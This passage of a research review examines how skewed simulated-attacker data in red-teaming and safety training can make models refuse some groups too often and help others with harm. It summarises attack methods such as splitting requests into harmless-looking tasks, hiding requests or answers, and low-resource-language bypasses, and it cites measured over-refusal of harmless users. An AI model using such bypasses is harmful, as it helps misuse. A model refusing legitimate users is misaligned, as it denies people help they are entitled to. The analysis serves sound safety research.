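Judging skew against user data also assumes that attackers resemble customers, which is wrong for some harms. OpenAI's February report describes a Chinese state effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and a sample of ordinary users would contain nothing like it. User data gives the wrong location for people who evade regional blocks. When the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

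### Equal numbers from every group

Equal coverage is the best standard for testing whether a target model treats groups of people differently. It gives every group enough attempts for a reasonably precise result, and it doesn't require knowing how many real attackers belong to each group.

The overall success rate from such a test doesn't describe what will happen in use, because it counts a group with 1% of the users as heavily as one with 50%. The developer can correct this by weighting the results. Deciding what counts as a group is harder. "Asian" could be one group or forty, and each choice changes what equality means. Combining traits also multiplies the groups. Ten countries, five age bands, three genders and five motives make 750 kinds of attacker, so a set of 1,000 would contain only one or two of each.

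Equal coverage can even create the link between a group and harmful prompts that it seems to prevent. Suppose one of ten groups has 2% of the users. In a training set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, equal coverage gives that group 100 attacks. If the harmless prompts follow the user population, only 20 of them come from the group, so 83% of its prompts are harmful. Equalising the attackers helps only if the developer also equalises the harmless prompts.

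### Weighting harms by severity

The remaining option is to ignore who the attackers are and cover the worst things they could do. This best fits the purpose of safety testing, because helping one person make a biological weapon is a more serious failure than helping a thousand people write spam. A set that matched the frequency of real misuse would probably contain far more spam than attempts to make weapons.

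The score that Guru and colleagues use is an example of such weighting. They add its three parts instead of multiplying them, because multiplication gives zero whenever one part is zero. An inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working cyberweapon has no harmful intent, so multiplication would score that person zero even though the model had provided dangerous help. A test set weighted by the sum would keep accidental attackers, whom a request for "malicious users" would leave out.

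However, the result depends heavily on the scale. The 54 accounts that moved through hacked networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Weighting every account by its score would raise their share of the set only from 6.5% to 7.8%. A spying campaign that broke into government systems in several countries got the maximum score of 100, but would count for little more than two average accounts. The score is meant to help defenders decide what to look at first, and an account with twice the score has not necessarily done twice the damage. A developer would need a much steeper scale for a test set, and would have to justify its values.

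Weighting by severity also leaves the generating model to determine the attackers' identities. If that model gives most of its bioweapon makers the same nationality, increasing the weight on biological weapons will also increase the weight on that nationality. The records can't be used to correct this, because Anthropic withheld the countries in its biology cases to protect the scientists. Weighting by severity can also displace common harms such as stalking by a former partner, which affect many users but rarely cause mass deaths.

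A developer will probably need more than one of these standards, because they serve different purposes. Severity is a good guide to which harms to test, and misuse records are a good guide to how the simulated attackers should behave. Equal coverage suits comparisons between groups. For training, none of them is sufficient unless the harmless prompts contain the same mix of identity cues as the attack prompts.

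### Whether attackers need to be realistic at all

A common objection is that red-teaming looks for the worst case, so simulated attackers don't need to resemble real ones. If an absurd character gets dangerous instructions out of a model, they are just as dangerous as if a realistic character had gotten them, and a real attacker could copy the trick.

The objection is right when the aim is to find a weakness, one success is enough to prove it, and the developer can fix it without teaching the model anything about the character. It also applies to OpenAI's model-written prompt injections, which have no persona. But it doesn't apply when a developer reports a success rate as an estimate of real risk, because the rate depends on which attackers were in the test.

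Tests with unrealistic attackers can also miss the worst case. In one Iranian operation, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less reliable when the user divided the work into small, harmless-looking programming tasks. A Russian buyer evading trade controls sent requests for quotes and supplier searches that Anthropic calls individually mundane. A test with only exaggerated villains would miss both cases because realistic behaviour exposes the weakness, though the attacker's age or religion may still be irrelevant.

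Identity matters again once the attacks become training data. A search for the worst case keeps the attacks that succeed, including those that succeed because of who the attacker claims to be. Suppose a model is more likely to answer questions about poisons when the user seems to be a worried mother. The search will then collect many attacks that pose as worried mothers, however rare such mothers are among real poisoners, and training on those attacks could make the model less likely to answer real mothers. No published experiment appears to have tested this, but it follows from how such searches select attacks.

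The developer can check by rerunning each successful attack without the mother. If the attack still works, the developer can train on that version. If it fails, her identity is part of the weakness, and the training set also needs harmless questions about poisons from worried mothers.

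## How skewed attack data could change what a model learns to refuse

Besides teaching the target model to refuse, a developer can train a separate *classifier*, a model that reads conversations and blocks the dangerous ones. Skew in the training examples can affect either model.

If an identity cue is common in attacks and rare in harmless prompts, a model trained on that data can learn to treat the cue as a sign of danger and refuse innocent people whose prompts contain it. The model can also help with some harmful requests because nobody simulated the kinds of attackers who would make them.

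### From a list of topics to training examples

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the data used to train classifiers that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team began with a "constitution", here meaning a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include the chemistry of cooking and high-school laboratory work.

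A model that was not trained to avoid harm then wrote queries on the listed topics and answers to them. It still refused sometimes, so a second model filtered out the refusals. The team made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known attack methods. For some versions, a model also generated new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, the team mixed in harmless queries and answers from outside contractors.

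Adding harmless examples written from the permitted list made the classifiers more than 40% better at catching attacks than classifiers trained with only the contractors' harmless data. These examples help because the team sets each classifier's threshold by how many harmless queries it is allowed to block. A classifier that can distinguish harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry can use a stricter threshold and stay within that limit.

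However, harmless examples can also be too similar to harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues left model-invented attacks out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly benign examples that came with them resembled forbidden topics so closely that they confused the training. Benign twins could cause the same trouble if nobody checks that they are benign.

No step in this process describes the person asking, so persona skew has no obvious way to affect it. Identity cues could still enter the data by accident. If the contractors mostly wrote standard English, for example, other dialects would be rare among the harmless queries. The classifier is also instructed to flag completely unintelligible conversations and attempts to teach Claude a code or a new language. It might mistake someone mixing two languages it reads badly for someone writing in code. This is a guess, because the published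 refusal rates are given by topic, not by language or dialect.

### What the classifiers refused

The table gives the refusal figures from Sharma and colleagues and from the follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). WildChat is a public collection of chatbot conversations. MMLU and GPQA are sets of exam questions, with GPQA at graduate level.

| Classifiers | Tested on | Refused |
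|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all four weapon types | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% |
| Improved version, all four weapon types | Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
| Chemical weapons only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Chemical weapons only | Harmless chemistry chats from WildChat | 3.4% more, on top of Claude's own 3.6% |
| Chemical weapons only | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
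| Chemical weapons only | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |
| 2026 successor | Claude traffic, December 2025 | 0.05% |

Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% does not come from the successor's new design. When Cunningham and colleagues set up the older design again for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The traffic figures also count any requests that the classifiers were right to block.

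The differences between topics are more relevant to skew. The same classifiers that added 0.38 points to refusals on general traffic blocked about a quarter of the graduate chemistry questions. Chemists are also a group of users, and false refusals of their questions would barely affect the average. Sharma and colleagues attribute these errors to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry, and larger classifiers made fewer of them. So a high false refusal rate for one group doesn't prove that the training data was skewed against it.

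### When a cue becomes a sign of danger

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a certain dialect appears in 30% of the attacks in a training set and 5% of the harmless prompts. Two users ask the same ambiguous question, which is 10% likely to be harmful judging by its content alone, and one of them writes in the dialect. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

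P(harmful | dialect) = (0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.030 ÷ 0.075 = 40%

P(harmful | no dialect) = (0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.070 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 7.6%

If the system refuses whenever its estimate is above 30%, it will refuse the user who writes in the dialect and answer the other user.

The dialect doesn't matter for every question, as the same calculation shows for other kinds of content.

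| Chance of harm from content alone | With the dialect | Without it | Result at a 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.7% | Both get an answer |
| 10% | 40% | 7.6% | Only the dialect user gets a refusal |
| 30% | 72% | 24% | Only the dialect user gets a refusal |
| 60% | 90% | 52.5% | Both get a refusal |

The dialect determines the outcome when the chance of harm, based on the content, is between about 7% and 37%. Similarly, the audit of emergency calls found that the suspect's identity made almost no difference when the violence was clear.

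If real attackers use the dialect no more often than anyone else, the correct estimate is 10% for both users, and the 40% comes entirely from the make-up of the training set. Enough benign twins in the dialect would bring both estimates back to 10%.

A language model doesn't work through this formula, and the formula assumes that the dialect is equally common in attacks on every topic. But training rewards a model for predicting which prompts to refuse, so any cue that improves the prediction can be useful.

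### Harmless wording that triggers refusals

The closest test of this mechanism in safety training is *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), who point out that harmful prompts also contain a lot of harmless material. For example, someone who wants help faking a customer testimonial also mentions making a video and says "Can you help me". The team had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest, then measured how often models refused these harmless versions.

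The safety training in this experiment tries to reduce

total error = α × error on harmful prompts + (1 − α) × error on harmless prompts

where α sets how much the harmful prompts count. A version of Llama 3 8B with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of the twins before this training. It refused all of them after training with α = 1, which ignores the harmless prompts, and 71% with α = 0.2.

The 100% figure is weak evidence, since a model that never sees a useful answer can learn to refuse everything. Even a model trained with about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, so this training was much cruder than that of any model a company would release. Rewording the twins gave better evidence. With α = 0.2, the refusal rate fell from 71% to 45% as the team made the twins less like the original attacks, so the model was responding at least partly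 to the resemblance.

Xue and colleagues then replaced the 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless ones based on the attacks. Refusals of the maths problems fell to 1%. Refusals of ordinary user queries fell from 57% to 21%, still above the 5% refused before safety training. However, the attack success rate on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

This experiment did not test identity cues. A name or a dialect could presumably have the same effect, but a name is only a few letters in a prompt, whereas these twins kept most of the original wording. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that demographic keywords alone can trigger refusals of harmless prompts, but because it audited finished models, it can't show whether skewed attacks caused those refusals.

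Larger models may rely less on such cues because they understand the request better, and the chemistry results support this. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) suggests otherwise. Its experiments trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about people they had no information on. The models gave this answer less often when the data contained stronger misleading correlations, and making them larger didn't help. This is only an analogy, because those models were learning to admit ignorance rather than to recognise danger.

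### What happened with toxicity classifiers

The best-documented case of a cue becoming a sign of danger comes from toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments. These classifiers judge what people post and don't answer requests, so they too are only an analogy for refusal training, but they learn from labelled text in a very similar way.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier at Jigsaw, a Google sister company. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, Bayes' rule implies that about 58% of comments containing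 "gay" were toxic. Treating the word as a sign of toxicity predicted the labels well but was unfair to gay people.

The fix was to add 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. The team added enough of them to bring each word's share of toxic examples down to the average, and did so separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, which they made by putting different identity words into a set of templates. For each word, they took the difference between its false alarm rate and the overall rate, and added up these differences:

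total gap = Σ |overall false alarm rate − false alarm rate for the word|

The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding 4,620 random passages left it slightly higher, at 77.72. The classifier remained about as accurate on ordinary comments. One classifier could score at most 51, one point for each identity word, so the totals presumably combine the ten copies that the team trained. If so, the average gap per word fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The type of harmless data therefore mattered more than the amount, but the fix removed less than a third of the gap.

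Developers can get a similar effect without collecting new text. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) reweighted the training examples so that identity words no longer predicted the label. They report less bias and little loss of accuracy. Both methods require a list of the words to correct, and the features of a dialect are much harder to list.

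Dialect also caused a different problem, which more data would not have solved. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In the first, a classifier flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. In the second, 26.0% of the tweets in African American English were wrongly flagged as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

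The problem here was the labels. The people who labelled the tweets saw only the text and often misjudged expressions that are friendly within the dialect. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, in 42.5% of ratings of the African American English tweets, the rater thought the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect. The classifiers' real error rates were probably higher than the figures above, because the researchers measured errors against the original labels. If a classifier repeated a labeller's mistake of calling a friendly tweet offensive, they counted its answer as correct.

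In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) later tested automatic remedies, such as special training methods and filters that remove suspiciously easy examples. These had limited success, especially with dialect. Correcting the labels worked better. The team had GPT-3 translate tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and changed the label if a classifier found the translation harmless. This was only a demonstration, since a model had produced the new labels.

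They also found that cleaner data doesn't guarantee a fairer classifier. In one filtered set, identity words were more strongly associated with toxicity than in the original data, yet a classifier trained on the filtered set wrongly flagged fewer harmless mentions of those identities. Counting the cues in a set of attacks may therefore be a poor way to predict what a model will learn from them.

The problem with dialect persists. According to recent research summarized in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters disproportionately remove African American English from the text language models first learn from, leaving it in as little as 0.007% of the documents in some major datasets. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are also about 4% less accurate on text in this dialect. Because developers use reward models to train chatbots, this evidence is more closely related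 to refusal training than the evidence from tweet classifiers, but it concerns the quality of answers, not whether to refuse.

If a cue is too common in the simulated attacks, the developer can add harmless prompts that contain it. But if a judge model mistakes harmless prompts in some dialect for attacks, more such prompts would only give it more to mislabel, so someone who knows the dialect has to check the labels.

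### Attackers nobody imagined

The second mechanism is a gap in the training data, and it doesn't require a false association. When the data doesn't include some way of asking for harmful help, the model has to generalize from other examples to refuse requests made that way.

A safeguard can often block kinds of attack that were missing from its training data. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on thousands of attacks that used such unfamiliar methods. The system blocked about 95% of them, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. But people on the same team had assembled these attacks, and all of them sought answers to the same ten questions. The researchers also report that when they trained a model directly on successful attacks, what it learned did not carry over reliably from ordinary text to computer code.

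Cunningham and colleagues describe two families of attack that further testing showed could get past the older classifiers. The attacker either scatters the request through harmless-looking material or has the model disguise its answer. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design. After changes that included judging each answer together with its question, they found one in 198,000 attempts. These attacks were found because someone thought to try them, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers represented only some of the people who might attack the system.

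Besides these gaps in methods, there is evidence of gaps in language. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test based on African languages and cultural settings, finds that the models used to screen conversations perform unevenly across languages. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages in its main test, reports that a fairly small amount of training on culturally specific examples can improve safety. This suggests that the problem is at least partly missing data, which developers can address. *AfriGuard* also reports that it is still unclear how well such improvements carry over to other languages and kinds of harm.

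A gap like this is easy to miss because the people who build the training set often build the test as well. Suppose 1% of harmful requests come from a kind of attacker nobody simulated, and the model helps with 40% of these but only 2% of the rest. It then helps with about 2.4% of all harmful requests. A test with only the usual simulated attackers would measure 2% and would not reveal that the model helps one group twenty times as often.

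The two mechanisms can also combine. If the earlier dialect's numbers were reversed, so that it appeared in 5% of attacks and 30% of harmless prompts, the dialect would become a sign of safety. A request that is 40% likely to be harmful based on its content would drop to 10% when written in the dialect, and the system would answer it. Without the dialect, the same request would rise to 47.5%, and the system would refuse it.

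A model could learn to treat a cue as a sign of harmlessness if a developer adds too many harmless prompts containing it while trying to fix the first mechanism. The same could happen if a generating model overcorrects by never portraying members of some group as attackers but including plenty of them among the harmless users. Real attackers could then exploit the cue, since anyone can claim an identity or imitate a way of writing. If a cue is missing from both the attacks and the harmless prompts, the model learns nothing about it from them, and the result depends on how well the model generalises.

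### Bias that grows from one model to the next

Attacks written by one model help train the next, which may then write attacks for its own successor, so skew in the attacks could build up with each generation.

Researchers have studied a related problem called *model collapse*, in which models that learn from the output of earlier models gradually lose whatever was rare in the original data. Random sampling alone can cause this loss. Suppose 1% of the attackers in one set are elderly fraudsters, and a developer creates 100 new attackers at random using that set's proportions. The chance that the new set contains no elderly fraudsters is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it contains none, and each later set uses the proportions of the one before, no later set will contain any either.

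Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias grows in a similar loop. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In one version the model completed the openings of real biographies, and in another it imitated three examples.

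The researchers measured bias by asking the model to identify people's professions and comparing its accuracy for men and women. When the model completed real openings, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 20.4 by the fourth round and was 19.4 after the fifth. When it imitated examples, the score rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell back to 13.5. That fall may not mean the model became fairer, because its accuracy at identifying professions also dropped, from 80% to 72%, and a model that is less accurate for everybody has less room for a gap.

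Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first-round results support this, at least when the model completed real openings. The gap score rose to 15.8 while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. By the fifth round, however, the knowledge score had fallen from 42% to 32% in one version and to 25% in the other, which is what guessing would give with four options per question. They also point out that the model kept getting better at predicting text. But they measured this on each round's training data, which the model had largely written itself, so it's weak evidence that the model wasn't collapsing.

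*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) studies a single round, which is closer to what most developers do. The researchers mixed model-written examples with varying amounts of gender and cultural bias into training data and measured the effects on ten tasks, mainly with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. The effects were complex enough that the paper offers no simple rule and calls for more research.

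Neither experiment trained a model to refuse harmful requests, so both are analogies. The loop is also probably weaker in safety training, because a target model learns to refuse the attacks in its training data, while the model in the biography experiment learned to write more text like its own. An attacker model that trains on its own successes is a closer match to the biography experiment. Perez and colleagues built one, and it fixated on invisibility.

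Keeping enough human-written data in the training set can prevent or limit model collapse, according to earlier research that Proskurina and colleagues review. For attack data, that would mean including prompts from human testers and from real misuse in every new training set. Both sources have some skew, but they can include kinds of attacker that the generating model no longer produces.

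## Who is refused and who is helped: measured differences between user groups

Researchers can test whether a finished model treats groups of users differently even if they know nothing about its training. They send the same requests with different identity cues and compare how often the model refuses. These tests have found some large gaps, but the results differ on which groups are worse off, and most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025.

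### Three ways of introducing an identity

With an *assigned persona*, the prompt tells the model to act as someone, such as a Muslim woman. With a *stated identity*, users say who they are, for example by giving their age and job before asking a question. With an *inferred identity*, the model picks up an unstated identity from a name, dialect, language or the topics discussed.

A simulated attacker's prompt can state the attacker's identity or imply it, but it wouldn't normally tell the target model to adopt that identity unless the attack uses role play. So a model that refuses more often when told to play a Muslim isn't necessarily more likely to refuse Muslim users.

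Some studies test whether a model refuses to discuss a group that the prompt mentions or shows. Their results concern the group as a topic rather than as users, so a white user who asks about Black people could get the same refusal as a Black user.

### Models told to play someone

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 15 personas to 16 open models and set them three harmless tasks. The models refused 1.37% of the time when asked to decide whether one sentence followed from another, 5.64% when asked to rate how polite a text was, and 14.68% when asked to rate how offensive it was.

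Two old models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, account for most of the average refusal rate on the offensiveness prompts. They refused 77% and 87% of these prompts, and without them the average would be about 5%. The newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%, and Qwen2.5 32B never refused. Google's newer Gemma model refused more often than its older one, with refusals rising from 0.2% for the first 7B version to 13% for Gemma 2 9B. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona.

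Black personas drew the most refusals, 14.67% on average, followed by white personas at 12.34%. No other persona exceeded 8.5%. The words "Black" and "white" may have made the prompt look like it was about racism, though not every racial label had this effect, since Asian personas didn't reach the top five. An association between certain groups and danger would not explain these results well, because white personas ranked second and men, who make up most of the people arrested for violent crime, were near the bottom at 4.32%.

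The wording of the prompts may also matter. In the published prompts for the sentence task, the model has to predict how "a Black person", for example, would classify the sentences. If the offensiveness prompts took the same form, the models had to guess how Black people in general would judge an insult, and declining to do that is arguably not a false refusal. Refusals also depended on how freely the model could answer. Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B refused 52% and 40% of the offensiveness prompts that left the form of the answer open. Given their averages over all prompts, they must have refused almost none of the prompts that required a label.

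An earlier study points to the same sensitivity to wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, assigned 162 personas to seven models, including GPT-4. In five of the seven, "black person" was the most refused racial persona. Its average refusal rate was 9.0%, close to the 10.5% for a person with a fascist ideology. But Gemma 7B refused 28.7% of prompts as a "black person" and only 3.0% as an "african-american person". On questionnaires about social attitudes, GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse with the first label as with the second. Bias against the group itself should have affected both labels.

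### Users who say who they are

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) opened each conversation with a short biography of the user, then made a sensitive request. GPT-3.5, the model they tested, also wrote the biographies, five for each group. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users but not others, so the gaps they measured between groups are probably wider than those for everyday requests.

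The clearest gap was between conservative and liberal users. GPT-3.5 refused right-leaning requests, such as one for a plan to dismantle public healthcare, 44% of the time for conservatives and 76% of the time for liberals. It refused left-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% of the time for liberals. If both kinds of request count equally, the overall refusal rates are 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals, so an audit that compared only the totals would have found almost no difference.

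When users requested information that OpenAI's rules restricted, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It refused the oldest users least often. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers about 5% more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles.

These demographic results are less certain than the political ones. Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same racial group and found that refusal rates for restricted information differed significantly. Five biographies are too few to average out such differences. The biographies of Asian Americans also always named the country their family came from, while those of Black and white users often didn't, so the groups differed in more than ethnicity. In any case, a stereotype of the typical attacker can't easily explain why women were refused more often than men.

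In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave language models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with or without a biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described someone who had little education and was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B refused such users no more often than anyone else.

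Claude often explained that a question was too technical for someone with the user's background, which is a judgment about ability rather than intentions. The researchers found its language to less educated users condescending or mocking in 43.7% of cases, and it sometimes imitated broken English. Suspicion about users' intentions may also have played a part. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude avoided questions about nuclear power, weapons and drugs, but also about anatomy and women's health, which have little to do with security.

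Both studies used an artificial situation, since few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. The researchers also admit that the biographies of less educated users were caricatures. However, both papers point out that ChatGPT can now remember facts about its users between conversations, so a model may have a biography of the user even when nobody has typed one in the current conversation.

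### Help with crimes

The largest test combining stated identities with harmful requests is the EVIL benchmark, from *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). It has 5,747 requests for help with 269 types of crime, about half based on Chinese court cases and half on American ones. A language model rewrote the facts of each case as an informal first-person account. The researchers then added one of 50 aims, such as finding tools for the crime or inventing an excuse afterwards. A second model judged whether each reply gave any help.

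GPT-4o helped with about 43% of the requests in both countries. Among the other models, the share of American requests helped with ranged from 15% for Llama 3.1 8B to 75% for Mistral's Magistral.

Wang and colleagues then added identities to the requests and tested two models in each setting. The table shows how many more requests out of 100 received help for one group than for another, using the midpoint of each reported confidence interval.

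| More help for | Than for | GPT-4o, China | DeepSeek-R1, China | GPT-4o, US | o3-mini, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | Young adults | 6 | 5 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Non-religious people | Religious people | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | The majority | Not significant | Not significant | 5 | 4 |
| Women | Men | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

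The gender result doesn't rule out a small difference. Every request appeared once with a man and once with a woman, but the statistical test didn't account for this pairing, so small differences were harder to detect.

People in less prestigious jobs also got more help with illegal activities. The effect was consistent but small. If prestige scores run from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's results imply a difference of about five percentage points between the bottom and the top of the scale.

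Whether a model helped depended more on the request than on the user. In the Chinese cases, GPT-4o was about 13 points more likely to help with a non-violent crime than a violent one. Models were especially likely to help with gambling, smuggling, drug offences and disorderly conduct, and less likely to help with offences that carry longer prison sentences. Short sentences are far more common in real courts, so the models' safeguards were weakest against the most common crimes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' training text focuses on sensational crime. Simulating only terrorists and master hackers as adversaries could presumably leave the same weakness.

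DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could score how warm and competent each group appeared in that reasoning. Warmth here includes sincerity and moral intent. The model gave more help with illegal activities to groups that scored low on either measure. This is surprising because the model should have been more careful with groups that its reasoning portrayed as less moral.

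Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may be biased against some groups and so predict less lawful behaviour from them. For example, its reasoning attributed weaker moral expectations to people without a religion. Or its training against bias may have made it too accommodating towards disadvantaged users. The second explanation would fit the differences by race better than those by religion, since it isn't obvious why such training would favour people without a religion. A correlation between groups isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

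The team also gave Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 extra safety training with widely used public datasets. Training the models to imitate good answers made Llama more likely to help with crimes in both countries and Qwen more likely to do so in the Chinese cases. Training them to prefer better answers over worse ones worked somewhat better, but the improvements were small and inconsistent. Both models had already received safety training from their makers, and the new data also contained examples of general helpfulness, so the extra training may have weakened existing safeguards. The experiment measured overall safety, not the gaps between groups.

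### Identities that models infer

Models can infer a user's identity even if the user never states it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations in which a user asked three small open models for everyday advice. Some users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link to a particular group. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to see which group the model associated with the user.

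After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe read "Asian" from Gemma 2 9B 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 24.6% and zero. The topics sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves, and the probe read the wrong gender from Llama up to 38.6% of the time. When users asked directly what their race or gender was, the models almost never named the stereotyped group, so asking a model doesn't reliably reveal what it has inferred.

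The probe may overstate how much the model infers, because a conversation about miso soup will activate ideas about Japan whether or not the model has inferred anything about the user. But the topics also affected some answers. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Neplenbroek and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so it is unknown whether these inferences affect refusals. If they do, a developer couldn't remove the attackers' identities from a training set just by deleting statements such as "I'm a 19-year-old man".

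Dialect is one of the few inferred cues that researchers have linked to refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* compared it with stated identity, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models had to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In each prompt, the user either claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean salesman, or wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singlish (a Singaporean form of English) or standard English.

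Refusals went up when users said they were Black but fell almost to zero when they wrote in either dialect. The toxicity classifiers were biased in the opposite direction, against African American English. The paper calls the drop in refusals a "dialect jailbreak", but the prompts were harmless, so the drop was an improvement. However, the answers to dialect users were more negative, especially about politics and religion, which could be harmful. They were also slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, so part of the negativity may have come from Wikipedia.

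The experiment used only one instruction per dialect, and the sentence to complete stayed in standard English. The instruction in African American English opened with "Yo", and a casual tone might weaken a model's safeguards no matter who the user seems to be. Prompts written by native speakers could have a different effect.

Dialect doesn't always affect how often a model refuses. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, when given tweets in pairs, refused 11% of prompts for both African American and standard English. A small OpenAI model and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused. Fine-tuning meant to make Llama fairer lowered both of its refusal rates but created a gap between them, with 2.9% of prompts refused for standard English and 5.5% for African American English.

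### Languages other than English

The widest gaps in compliance with harmful requests are between languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Users don't have to say who they are, because the language alone can get past most of the model's refusals.

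The figures may overstate how much the model helps, because a model that writes poor Bashkir can agree to a request and then produce nonsense. *TukaBench* (2026), which tests English and six African languages, therefore counts off-target and incoherent answers separately. For harmful requests, the combined total of these answers and successful attacks was higher in languages with less training text.

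*TukaBench* found no clear gap in refusals of harmless requests between English and the African languages. Models often refused close to half of these requests, apparently because of alarming words in otherwise innocent questions. But speakers of African languages got more answers that didn't address their questions, a disadvantage that wouldn't show up in a count of refusals alone.

### Groups as the subject of a request

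*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, the newest model in these refusal studies. Each model was asked to complete the same 4,900 sentences about social groups in both English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili, while Gemini never refused. About 60% of GPT-5.2's refusals concerned race or ethnicity.

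The paper gives the refusal rate for "Black person" as 17.8%, but this is probably a mistake. Each group appeared in 50 sentences, so the rate must be a multiple of 2%. The figure matches 30 of the 169 refusals, and 30 refusals in 50 sentences would be a rate of 60%.

Zhang and colleagues count all of these as false refusals, which is debatable because openings such as "A [group] tends to..." strongly encourage stereotypes, and GPT-5.2 supplied one in more than 40% of cases. On race and ethnicity, its stereotype rate rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. Fewer refusals in Swahili could explain most of that rise. The paper's statistics imply about 600 race and ethnicity sentences in each language, and GPT-5.2 refused 104 of the English ones. If the judge counted refusals as free of stereotypes, the rate among the English sentences GPT-5.2 completed was about 47%. English speakers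 therefore received fewer stereotypes because of the refusals, but also fewer harmless answers.

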